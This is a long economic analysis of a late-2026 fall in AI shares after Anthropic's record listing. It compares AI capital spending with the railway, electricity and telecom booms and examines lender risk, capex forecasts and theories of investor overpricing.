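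The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports several explanations for the fall. One fund manager thought the shares had been too expensive. Others worried that a slowdown in data-centre construction would hold back Anthropic's development, that staff would sell their shares, or that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, would force prices down. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive.

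All these concerns still applied nine days later, when the shares were 59% above their low. To give investors a 10% return, Anthropic would have needed annual profits, starting in five years, of about $96 billion at the low, $105 billion at $83 a share, and $152 billion at the 3 December price. It is hard to believe that anyone learned enough about AI in those nine days to raise a careful profit forecast by more than half. New shares often swing like this. Facebook's fell below their offering price on the second day of trading in 2012.

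Despite the swings, the total Anthropic raised grew from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, because the banks that sold its shares used their option to buy more.

### Who lost most

By 20 November, Nvidia was 48% below its peak and Micron, which makes memory chips, was 53% below, according to Fakti's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. Oracle was down 60%. CoreWeave had risen more than fourfold after its listing but had since fallen back to near its original price.

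Some of these losses only undid recent gains. Micron's shares had nearly quadrupled in three months before they fell, and $100 invested before the rise would still have been worth a little under $190 afterwards.

Shares in the richest hyperscalers fell much less than those of their suppliers. On 5 November, AMD lost 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%. Daily Sabah cites an AFP calculation that the Magnificent Seven technology companies, which include those four and Nvidia, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in six weeks. Nvidia's market value fell 48% from $5.7 trillion, a loss of about $2.7 trillion, which may be as much as two-thirds of the total.

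Companies outside technology also fell at first. In the week to 20 November, the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies lost 7.5%, nearly as much as the S&P 500's 8.6%. But by 27 November the Russell was up 10.8% for the year and the Nasdaq only 3.8%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/27/2026* (2026). On 4 December, the S&P 500 lost 1.5% even though more of its companies rose than fell, because Nvidia and a few other falling companies make up so much of the index.

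### What lenders charged

On 25 November, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer at today's price gets if the borrower pays in full, so it rises when the price falls. For example, a bond that pays $9 a year and repays $100 after five years yields 18% if its price drops to $72.

A yield that high means lenders saw a serious risk of default. Suppose someone lends $100 for a year at 18% and would recover $40 if the borrower defaulted. If the chance of default is one in six, the lender can expect to make 5%, about what US government bonds paid. Lenders also want a higher return for taking risks, so the chance they had in mind was probably lower than one in six.

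CoreWeave's interest payments on its existing bonds did not change. But it has relied on borrowing to grow, and it would have to pay far more interest on new bonds than a company can easily earn from renting out chips.

Investors can also insure against a company failing to repay its debts by buying credit default swaps. The cost of five-year swaps reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Business Standard. A record cost can still be low, especially for a company as profitable as Alphabet. Strong borrowers could still raise money. On 1 December, Amazon set out to borrow $13 billion through convertible notes, and its shares rose that day, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

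### The causes people offered

Voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict new data centres. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) attributes the backlash to electricity bills, citing research that data centres raise prices more for households than for businesses. The day after the election, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering building abroad.

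Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that companies would abandon at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States, and that up to 20% could face long regulatory delays (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). He now expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027, not in 2028 or 2029.

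Losing a tenth of the planned sites could explain a 17% fall in AMD's shares if it cut expected profit growth from 5% to 4% a year. At a 10% discount rate, that change lowers the present value of expected profit by 17%.

The votes therefore explain the fall on 5 November fairly well, including why suppliers' shares fell more than those of companies that already owned many data centres. They explain less of the whole episode, because the Nasdaq was already about 7% below its record before that day and partly recovered the following week.

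**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring down inflation, and by late November traders thought another rise in December was almost certain. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.08% on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Higher rates hurt AI companies more than most because more of their expected profit is years away.

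The rise in interest rates was too small to cause such a large fall. For a company whose profits grow 5% a year, raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.25% lowers its value by about 5%. Nvidia fell 48%. The dates do not fit well either. Government bond yields fell on 5 November and 4 December, when AI shares dropped, and rose above 5% on 1 December, when chip shares jumped 4.7%. Higher rates probably made investors less willing to pay high prices, but they can't explain why chipmakers lost so much more than other companies.

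Doubts about debt better explain which companies suffered. Oracle, which had the largest fall in The Wall Street Journal's comparison, has to borrow to build the kind of data centre that Microsoft can pay for with its own cash. Nvidia does not have this problem, but some of its customers do, and it had invested in them and backed loans for their data centres. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about this support, according to Croucher, so it may sell less to customers who can't raise money elsewhere.

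Some investors had also borrowed to buy technology shares. In The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley says that so many "fast money" investors had cut their borrowed bets on technology that they might have to rush back in. Selling to reduce borrowing can push prices down further than the news justifies, much as calls on part-paid railway shares did in the 1840s.

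Investors kept selling AI shares despite good results. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The server maker HPE raised its revenue forecast, but its shares fell 16.3% in a day. Dell's shares also fell, although it raised its revenue and profit forecasts for the third time in a year. Investors seem to have accepted that orders were strong but doubted that customers could keep paying for so much equipment.

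On 1 December, S&P 500 companies were trading at about 17 times the profits analysts expected them to make, the lowest multiple since 2023. Either the forecasts were too high or the shares had become cheap.

Huang's return raised Nvidia's value by roughly $900 billion in a day, so investors clearly cared who ran the company. But the fall in its shares had other causes too, because his return did little more than reverse the loss from Nvidia's worst week. The reported percentages imply that the shares were about a third below their record on 13 November, before that week, and still about a third below it on 1 December, with Huang back.

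### Did anyone cut spending or report weaker demand?

News reports up to 4 December mention no hyperscaler cutting its spending plans because of the fall. Microsoft had trimmed its forecast in October, but only because suppliers were late. On 1 December, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company's growth plans were intact despite new American export controls. The same day, the data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease linked to a developer of frontier AI models. Building plans take months to change, though, so two months of unchanged plans are weak evidence about spending in 2028.

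OpenAI is the clearest case of weaker growth. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. People familiar with the company blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Three days earlier, a press report of OpenAI's ambitious revenue and investment plans had helped to lift AI shares, according to trend's *US-Börsen* (2026).

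OpenAI also scaled back its fundraising from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. It still had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it had no immediate need to cancel orders. Similarly, AMD's orders may not have weakened even though OpenAI missed its revenue target, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

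OpenAI's customers may also have moved to Anthropic, whose run rate rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion. The two companies' combined run rate rose from about $121 billion at the end of September to about $131 billion a month later. This total is rough because the companies calculate run rate differently, but it does not suggest that demand for AI was falling. Both companies have also cut prices on some models, which would slow revenue growth even if people used AI more.

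### Less belief in AGI, or dearer money?

James Mackintosh of The Wall Street Journal thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has already burst, and says nobody can tell yet whether a larger AI bubble is deflating too. In a Bloomberg article republished by Business Standard, Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, says investors feared that AI would earn less than they had hoped and that companies would then invest less. If so, the fall could lead to further falls, because lower share prices would make it harder to raise money for data centres, and chipmakers would then receive fewer orders. OpenAI's missed target is the kind of news that investors with these fears were expecting.

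Ives called the fall a "panic driven sell-off" and advised against selling. The investment firm BlackRock raised its rating of American shares because it thought the fall had made them a good buy. Both benefit when people invest, but the profits reported so far support their view. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners argued that slower spending would help, because hyperscalers would keep more of their cash and the boom would last longer.

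The pattern of losses suggests that investors mainly reconsidered suppliers' profits and the risk of lending to weaker companies. If they had stopped believing in AGI, the AI labs' valuations should have fallen at least as much as the chipmakers', because so much of the labs' value depends on AGI. OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking by 11%, while Nvidia's shares fell 48%. The labs are an imperfect test, however, because OpenAI's valuation was an asking price and Anthropic had no market price in October to compare against.

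Chipmakers could also lose this much value even if investors still expected AI to be very useful. In the Wachters' moderate scenario, AI pays off but capex still settles well below the 2026 forecast. Investors who came to think that scenario more likely would sell chip shares. Some may therefore have become less confident that AGI would come soon, even if they still expected AI to be profitable.

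News about what AI could do moved share prices in both directions. On 1 December, Anthropic said its models had found a theoretical way to break some of the mathematics behind encryption, though nobody could yet use it in a practical attack. Its shares fell more than 4% before closing 4% higher, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. More capable AI can increase sales but also lead to stricter regulation.

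Investors were still willing to finance an AGI company while AI shares were falling. According to Mint, they ordered more than $500 billion of Anthropic's shares, several times the amount on sale. True demand was smaller, because buyers often order more shares than they want, expecting to receive only some of them. Even so, they paid $93.5 billion for shares in a company that had made an operating profit in only one quarter, while lenders were demanding almost 18% from CoreWeave.

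## The booms side by side: size, finance and who kept the gains

British railway companies spent nearly £44 million in 1847, and the five hyperscalers expect to spend about $795 billion in 2026. To compare these sums, economists divide a boom's yearly investment by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. How the booms rank depends on what economists count as part of each one.

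### Peak spending as a share of GDP

Wachter and Wachter count all capital spending by the five hyperscalers, which rose from 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025. The spring forecast for 2026 is 2.4%, and their own estimate for 2027 is 3.4%. They put telecom investment at about 1.5% at its late-1990s peak, so on this count AI overtook telecoms in 2026.

This measure includes data centres abroad but compares them with American output alone. The $795 billion is about 0.7% of world output. The measure also leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and four younger cloud companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Epoch AI tries to count only investment in the United States, by adding up data-centre construction, networking equipment and whatever American companies spend on computers above the earlier trend.

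AI looks less unusual on a broader measure. Justin Fox, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), reported that total American investment in computers, communications equipment and software was 4.4% of GDP in mid-2025, just below the record of 4.6% at the end of 2000. The hyperscalers' capex then rose by 1.2 points of GDP between 2025 and 2026. If other technology spending kept pace with the economy, the broad measure would now be about 5.6%, roughly a fifth above the old record. This estimate is rough because some of the extra capex paid for buildings or went abroad.

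Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, puts British GDP in the 1840s at £460 million to £600 million, so one year's railway spending of £44 million was between 7% and 10% of GDP. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* gives 7%, and says railways took half of all the country's investment that year. By comparison, AI accounts for about 14% of American private investment in 2026.

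Estimates for American railways vary most. Fox divided the economist Melville Ulmer's spending figures by GDP and found an average of 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s, with a peak approaching 6%. The historian Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, gives a similar average of 2.5% but a peak of nearly 5%. Part of the gap between the peaks comes from spending in 1871, which was about $420 million, while Ahamed uses $400 million. The rest comes from GDP, which nobody measured at the time. MeasuringWorth's *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* explains that its early figures are interpolated between benchmark years. The evidence is not exact enough to narrow the peak beyond 5% to 6%.

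People also repeat the claim that railway investment reached 20% of GDP. A forum commenter, tripletao, asked for the source and instead found a paper that put the figure at 2.9% in the 1850s. Reaching 20% would have meant spending about $1.5 billion in one year, more than three times the peak annual spending. But the railways spent $1.44 billion over the four years from 1870 to 1873, nearly a fifth of one year's GDP, so the claim may have started as a four-year total.

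| Boom | What the figure counts | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | All money invested in railways, including land and legal fees | 1847 | about 7%, perhaps more |
| American railways | Track, buildings and trains, without land | 1871 | 5–6% |
| American power, telephone and streetcar companies | Their plant and equipment | 1929 | about 1.3% |
| American telecoms | Telecom investment alone | late 1990s | about 1.5% |
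| All American information technology | Computers, communications equipment and software | end of 2000 | 4.6% |
| All American information technology | The same, projected from mid-2025 | 2026 | about 5.6% |
| Five hyperscalers | All their capex worldwide, against American GDP | 2026 | 2.4% |

The electricity figure is the least satisfactory because it includes telephones and streetcars but leaves out what factories spent on their own motors and wiring.

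On the narrow count, the hyperscalers are spending about the same share of GDP as American railways did in an average year over two decades. But Vanguard shows AI spending rising by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in under four years, faster than in most of the four earlier investment cycles Vanguard compares it with. Spending on British railways rose faster still, from about 1% of GDP in 1843 to 7% in 1847.

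### Total spending, and how long it lasts

Booms also differ in total spending over several years. In 2025, The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* estimated that American AI firms had invested 3% to 4% of a year's GDP over four years, compared with 15% to 20% for British railways in the 1840s. The hyperscalers' capex from 2023 to 2026 comes to about $1.5 trillion, or nearly 5% of a year's GDP. Adding the Wachters' estimate for 2027 would bring the total to 8%. If spending then stayed at 3.4% of GDP a year, AI would reach the British railway total between 2029 and 2031.

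Much of that money will go toward replacing equipment bought earlier. American railways' track, buildings and trains lost less than 2% of their value a year in the early 1870s, so $100 spent on them was still worth more than $80 ten years later. At the rate the Wachters assume for AI equipment, $100 spent would be worth about $6 after ten years. The Economist, using company accounts that also cover longer-lived buildings, puts the average life of an American technology firm's assets at nine years, compared with 15 for telecom assets in the 1990s.

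The short life of AI chips is bad for the public if the boom ends badly. Fox points out that Americans still use fibre from the late 1990s and some railway infrastructure from 1873, whereas Nvidia's 2025 chips will probably be of little use in ten years. Much of the AI boom's legacy would be buildings, grid connections and software.

However, companies that survive a crash might benefit, because spare capacity would not last as long as it did in telecom. If the hyperscalers stopped buying, their equipment would lose more than half its value in three years, on the Wachters' assumption. The telecom carriers' unused fibre lay in the ground for over a decade.

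### Whose money, and who takes the loss

| Boom | Main source of money | How long the assets last | From peak spending to full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Individual shareholders, paying in instalments | Decades | About 15 years before the better companies earned what investors had hoped |
| American railways, 1870s | Bonds | Decades | About 10 years before spending passed its old peak |
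| American electricity, 1920s | Bonds and shares, many sold to small investors | Decades | Most factories had already switched |
| American telecoms, 1990s | High-yield bonds and loans from suppliers | About 15 years on average, longer for fibre | Over 10 years |
| AI, 2020s | Hyperscalers' cash, and increasingly debt and leases | About four to six years for servers, 20 for buildings | Unknown |

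The source of the money affects how a boom ends. According to Ahamed, American railways raised more than three-quarters of their money from bonds. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke had promised the Northern Pacific $100 million but had raised only $14 million when he began lending it his depositors' money. Within two years of his bank's failure, a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest. British railways relied on shareholders, so they could cut dividends and keep building.

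The AI boom has both kinds of company. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back shares in 2026 and kept building. CoreWeave has to borrow to grow, which is hard at the 18% its lenders wanted in November. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warns that AI investment has outgrown companies' own cash flow, according to Statement's *Is the AI Boom Heading for a Dotcom-Style Bust?* Ahamed shares this concern and thinks Oracle and the AI start-ups are the most likely to run short of cash.

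In 2025 The Economist was less worried about the largest companies, because they made up about a fifth of the value of the S&P 500 but only 2% of the investment-grade bond market, which left them plenty of room to borrow. They have since used some of that room.

The Economist also argues that a crash does more harm when losses fall on banks than when many investors each lose a little. After the British railway bust of the 1860s, banks held the bad loans and cut their lending, which deepened the slump. American banks have financed little of the AI boom directly, and much of the outside money has come from insurers, pension funds and other investors. But American households have more to lose, because shares make up about 30% of their net worth, up from 26% in early 2000. By one estimate, households spend about 14 cents less for each dollar of financial wealth they lose, so a $1 trillion loss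 would cut spending by $140 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP.

AI companies have more customers waiting than the telecom carriers had. Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, while most American fibre was unused in 2002. But strong demand today does not guarantee that added capacity will be used as heavily. British trains were also busy in 1845, and investors wrongly assumed that thousands of extra miles of track would be just as busy.

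### Who keeps the gains

Nordhaus reached his 2.2% by comparing profit margins with productivity. Suppose better methods cut costs by 3% in a year. If companies keep the whole gain, prices stay the same and margins widen. If customers get all of it, prices fall by 3% and margins don't change. If companies keep 7% of it, his estimate for the first year, prices fall by about 2.8%.

That first-year share then shrinks as imitators arrive. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever, and investors discount the future at 9% a year after allowing for growth. All those years of benefits are worth $100 ÷ 0.09, or $1,111, today. The innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Those profits are worth $7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, which is 2.2% of $1,111. The 9% is chosen to reproduce Nordhaus's result, but the example shows how the share kept depends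 on how much the innovator gets at the start and how fast rivals take it away. His 2005 paper repeated the estimate for major industries and still found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

The next table applies the method to the $40 trillion that Anthropic claims for knowledge work. The calculation assumes that AI does all of this work at no cost, which makes the value to society as large as possible. As in the worked estimate for AGI, it also assumes a 30% chance of success and a ten-year wait, discounted at 10% a year.

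| Share kept in the first year | How fast the profits shrink | Share of the total value kept | Expected profit today, all companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% a year | 2.2% | $1.1 trillion |
| 7% | 5% a year | 4.5% | $2.3 trillion |
| 7% | They don't shrink | 7% | $3.6 trillion |
| 50% | 20% a year | 16% | $8.0 trillion |
| 50% | 5% a year | 32% | $17 trillion |

The figure in the top row is less than half the combined valuation of Anthropic, worth about $1.3 trillion at its offering price, and OpenAI, which was seeking $1.25 trillion. Nordhaus's figure leaves out the normal return on money invested, so the comparison should subtract the several hundred billion dollars the companies have raised from their valuations, but a large gap would remain. If AI did only a quarter of the work, every figure in the last column would fall by three-quarters.

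Investors may still be right. They may expect AI to arrive sooner, or to create work that nobody pays for now, as in Russell's calculation. Otherwise they must expect AI companies to keep several times the share of the gains that innovators usually keep.

### Could AI companies keep more than usual?

If AI models do more of the research, as Anthropic hopes, a leading lab could pull further ahead. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its rival, and its better model lets it make 20% more progress than the rival each year. After three years it would be a little over a year ahead. Imitators would then take longer to erode its profits, which would move it down the table.

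Revenue in 2026 shows little sign of such a lasting lead so far. OpenAI outsold Anthropic in the first quarter but was well behind it by the autumn. However, AI may not yet do enough of the research for the effect to show.

Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to the models. In February 2026, according to Graylin, the American government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and moved defence work to OpenAI. Many subscribers then left OpenAI for Anthropic because they objected to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Graylin reasonably counts both as evidence that the labs' revenue is fragile. Railways were less exposed to this risk because most of their passengers had no other line to use.

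Very few companies can afford to train the best models, and prices often stay high in a market with two or three sellers. The BIS says that firms are spending on the assumption that only a handful of them will dominate, and it expects their race to produce overcapacity.

Overcapacity would push prices down especially far because the labs have to pay for much of their computing whether they use it or not. Suppose a lab has reserved capacity that costs $100 and expects to sell its output for $170. If demand is weak, it's better off selling for $60 than leaving the capacity idle, because $60 covers part of a bill it owes anyway. Its rivals face the same choice and cut their prices too. A dozen telecom carriers did roughly this, but even two sellers with large fixed bills could do it.

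While chips are scarce, no company has the spare capacity to start a price war. But much of the profit from a shortage goes to whoever owns the scarce resource, as Anthropic found when it had to buy extra computing in the third quarter. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter, $115.8 billion, was close to the combined annual revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The hyperscalers have also gained from their stakes in private AI companies. Graylin says these gains made up nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026. The gains are on paper and depend on the labs eventually earning profits. New chip and memory factories would end the shortage, though probably not for a few years.

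**Cheap and open models.** Graylin mainly argues that most customers don't need the best model. He claims that Chinese labs can make a profit with training costs a tenth of the American level, even after publishing their models for anyone to use. The exact ratio deserves some caution, because he gives it only as a summary claim and has long worked in the industry. Lower costs are plausible, though, because a lab that copies a method doesn't have to pay for the experiments that failed.

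A leading lab can lose revenue even from customers who stay. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on Claude, and an open model at a tenth of the price is good enough for 40% of its tasks. If the company moves those tasks, it saves $36 and Anthropic loses $40. To make up the loss, Anthropic would have to find harder work for the same customer, and its fast-growing sales to existing customers suggest that it has done so until now.

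China's government is also prioritizing wide use over building the best model. Its "AI Plus" plan sets targets of 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, Graylin writes. If open models spread that widely, they would limit what American labs could charge for ordinary work around the world. The labs might still earn a great deal from hard tasks, such as designing drugs or finding flaws in software, where a slightly better model is worth much more, but most of a $40 trillion wage bill pays for ordinary work.

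### Why investors overpay

Investors have often overestimated the share that innovators keep. A 2018 study cited by The Economist found that 37 of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000 came with bubbles. Economists explain this in different ways, which lead to different expectations for AI.

#### Carlota Perez's phases

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771, including the age of railways and the age of computers, each lasting fifty or sixty years. In the first half, which she calls installation, investors pour money into the new technology. Early successes make them expect quick gains everywhere, and in the frenzy that follows, share prices rise beyond what companies' likely earnings justify. A crash then leads to a turning point, when governments and businesses change their rules and habits.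 In the second half, deployment, the technology spreads through the economy and profits become steadier.

If AI begins a sixth technological revolution, Carlota Perez's theory predicts a frenzy, a crash and then decades of useful growth that builds on what the frenzy left behind. But much of what the railway and telecoms booms left behind was long-lasting track and cable, and AI's chips will have worn out before that growth gets far. If AI is a late product of the computer revolution, the crash already came in 2000, and there shouldn't be another frenzy on this scale.

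The scheme is easier to apply to the past than to the present, since nobody can be sure which phase they are in. It also fits some booms only loosely. Ahamed counts three separate booms and busts in American railway building between 1869 and 1896, whereas a single turning point would fit the scheme better.

#### Pástor and Veronesi's learning model

Pástor and Veronesi describe a boom and bust that can happen even when investors are rational. In their model, investors don't know how productive a new technology will be and learn as they go. Uncertainty alone can make shares expensive. Suppose a company will earn $1 next year and investors require a 10% return. If its profits are certain to grow by 5% a year, it is worth $1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. If they are equally likely to grow by 2% or 8% a year, it is worth either $12.50 or $50, and the average is about $31. Expected growth is 5% in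 both cases, but the possibility of faster growth adds more than half to the price.

The price later falls because the risk changes. As PWL Capital explains, a new technology begins as a small experiment, so its failure would hurt only the few companies involved. Investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, so they don't demand much extra return. Once the whole economy starts to adopt the technology, its failure would hurt everyone, and no mix of shares protects against that. If investors now require a 13% return, the same company is worth about $14.50, a fall of more than half, even though profit forecasts haven't changed.

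Pástor and Veronesi find support for the model in American railways from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005. They conclude that such bubbles are visible afterwards but impossible to predict, and that they are largest when uncertainty is high and adoption is fast. Both conditions hold for AI, so the model predicts large swings in AI shares even if AI succeeds. It also suggests that any fall should spread beyond technology companies, because the risk now affects the whole economy. Share prices in autumn 2026 fit this only partly. Shares in smaller American companies fell with the rest of the market in mid-November, but by the end of the month they were well ahead of the Nasdaq for the year.

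The model also assumes that investors interpret the evidence sensibly. British investors in 1846 could have calculated that their railways needed five times the industry's revenue, but hardly any did.

#### The big market delusion

*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) attributes the overpricing of companies in very large markets mainly to overconfidence. Such markets attract many founders, and both founders and their investors tend to overestimate their chances of success. Each company plans to win a good share of the market, and investors price it accordingly. Each plan may be reasonable on its own, but together they require more customers than exist, so the companies as a group are overpriced until investors notice. The paper's examples are online shopping, online advertising and cannabis. Damodaran (2019) expects people to say "never again" after each correction and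 then repeat the mistake with the next big market.

In the 2026 excessreturnspod interview *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, Damodaran gave a reason why investors don't learn from experience. People look back and believe they would have picked Amazon in 1999, although nothing about its success was obvious then. Their regret makes them afraid to miss the next one, and he thinks this fear explains why investors would value SpaceX at $2 trillion.

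This theory's claim about AI is the most specific of the three, because anyone can add up the plans. Under the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $349 billion in five years to justify its offering price. The same method gives about $336 billion for OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation it wanted. Together the two labs would need about $685 billion a year, roughly five times their combined run rate of $131 billion at the end of October. That would be 11% to 14% of the $5 trillion to $6 trillion that the world now spends on software and information technology, which is ambitious but not absurd.

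But Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs are competing for the same customers and need revenue too. If these rivals together expected as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, AI models would have to bring in nearly $1.4 trillion a year by about 2031, or roughly a quarter of today's software and technology budgets. Companies would have to pay for much of that with money they now spend on wages. The AI companies' plans can therefore all succeed only if AI replaces a good deal of paid work within five years and competition among them doesn't make the price of that work collapse.

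## Whether the incentive will last or peak

Spending on AI could fall because profits are smaller than investors hoped, as with the British railways of 1846, or because companies run out of money, as American railways did in 1873. The American companies started building again once credit returned, but more credit would not have made the weaker British lines profitable.

### What forecasters expect companies to spend

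On 2 November, three days before the first steep fall in AI shares, the bank UBS raised its forecasts for all AI capex to $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027. It also published its first forecast for 2028, $1.5 trillion (Asianet Newsable, 2026). These figures imply growth of 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028. In July, UBS had expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 25% and then 6% (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). The two forecasts cover different groups of companies, but both show growth slowing sharply in 2028.

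Forecasts made after the first fall still show a large rise in 2027. On 12 November, Moody's expected the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend close to $1 trillion that year, and by 30 November it expected them to spend more than $1 trillion, according to Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026). In late November, JPMorgan forecast that AI-related capex would nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off. It expects that in a quarter in late 2027 or early 2028, companies will plan no increase for the following quarter, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026).

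| Forecaster | Date | What the figure counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 2 November | All AI capex | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis | 13 November | AI chips only | $392 billion | $627 billion | about $760 billion |
| Moody's | 30 November | Capex of six companies | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion | |
| JPMorgan | late November | AI-related capex | a little over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion | about level |

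Forecasters disagree most about how fast spending will grow before it slows. According to Bloomberg, Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to spend 50% more in 2027, while the research firm Entext expects about 25% more. Morgan Stanley has the highest forecast for that year, $1.66 trillion for large cloud companies and specialised data-centre operators (*2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026)). For 2028, Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow by only 12%, while Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% (文 (2026), *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*).

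The largest cut came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip orders. On 13 November, eleven days after its previous forecast, it lowered its estimate of spending on AI chips by 19% for 2027, 28% for 2028 and 41% for 2029. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) puts the total cut for 2027 to 2030 at about $1.6 trillion. SemiAnalysis attributed the cut mainly to slower revenue growth at the AI labs and more cautious lenders, and less to the midterm elections. It still expects chip spending of $923 billion in 2030, according to *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

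The incentive could remain even if spending on data centres stopped growing, because companies would still be betting very large sums on automation. JPMorgan expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on data centres from 2027 to 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, no higher than its forecast for 2027. By the method used earlier for the hyperscalers, spending that much every year would eventually require AI revenue of about $3.1 trillion to $3.7 trillion a year. Under the assumptions of the worked estimate for AGI, AI would have to do 15% to 18% of the world's paid work to earn that revenue.

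### How long revenue can grow this fast

Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did then, it would reach about $320 billion in a year, $1.5 trillion in two years and $7 trillion in three, which is more than the world now spends on software and information technology. It would exceed today's world output before the end of the fifth year.

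Computing capacity would limit Anthropic's growth much sooner. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $195 billion over the four quarters after September 2026. If it still spent 59 cents of each dollar on computing, it would need about $115 billion of computing in that period, but it has contracted for $69.8 billion. It could buy more at short notice, but doing that in the third quarter helped push it into a loss. Growth therefore has to slow within about a year unless Anthropic finds much more capacity or uses much less computing to serve its customers.

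The results in the next table depend heavily on how fast growth slows. In the second row, each quarter's growth rate is a fifth lower than the last, so 47% becomes 38%, then 30%. In the third row, each rate is a third lower than the last.

| Growth after the third quarter of 2026 | Annualised revenue after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 47% a quarter | $317 billion | $1.5 trillion | $6.9 trillion | more than world output |
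| Falls by a fifth each quarter | $180 billion | $276 billion | $331 billion | $368 billion |
| Falls by a third each quarter | $134 billion | $155 billion | $160 billion | $161 billion |

Anthropic's offering price required revenue of about $349 billion in five years, so growth can slow a lot and still justify the price if margins widen as much as the price implied. In the third row, the company would earn less than half of what it needs, and its contracts for 2028 to 2030 would take a larger share of revenue than computing does now. It added about $22 billion of annualised revenue in the third quarter, down from $27 billion in the second. In October it added $10 billion, a faster monthly pace than in either quarter.

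OpenAI has less room to sustain its spending. Its revenue rose about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months. OpenAI expects to spend $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, which Hindustan Times now describes as commitments. Spread over four years, that is about $188 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue.

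### When automation can pay for itself

The incentive would be most secure if income from AI paid for the next round of building. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) works out when that happens and calls the point "automation breakaway". Before it, workers' savings fund some of the automation, although automation may be reducing the wages they save from. After it, the owners of machines and AI systems save enough to pay for further automation themselves.

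Suppose an economy produces $100 a year. Owners earn $40 of it and save 40%, or $16, while workers earn $60 and save 10%, or $6. If continued automation costs $20 a year, owners need $4 from workers. If automation then moves $15 of income from workers to owners, owners save $22 and no longer need the workers' money. Even if automation reduced output to $98, owners earning $54 of it would save $21.60, which is still enough. But if the next stage of automation cost $30 a year, owners would need workers' savings again, and workers would have less to lend.

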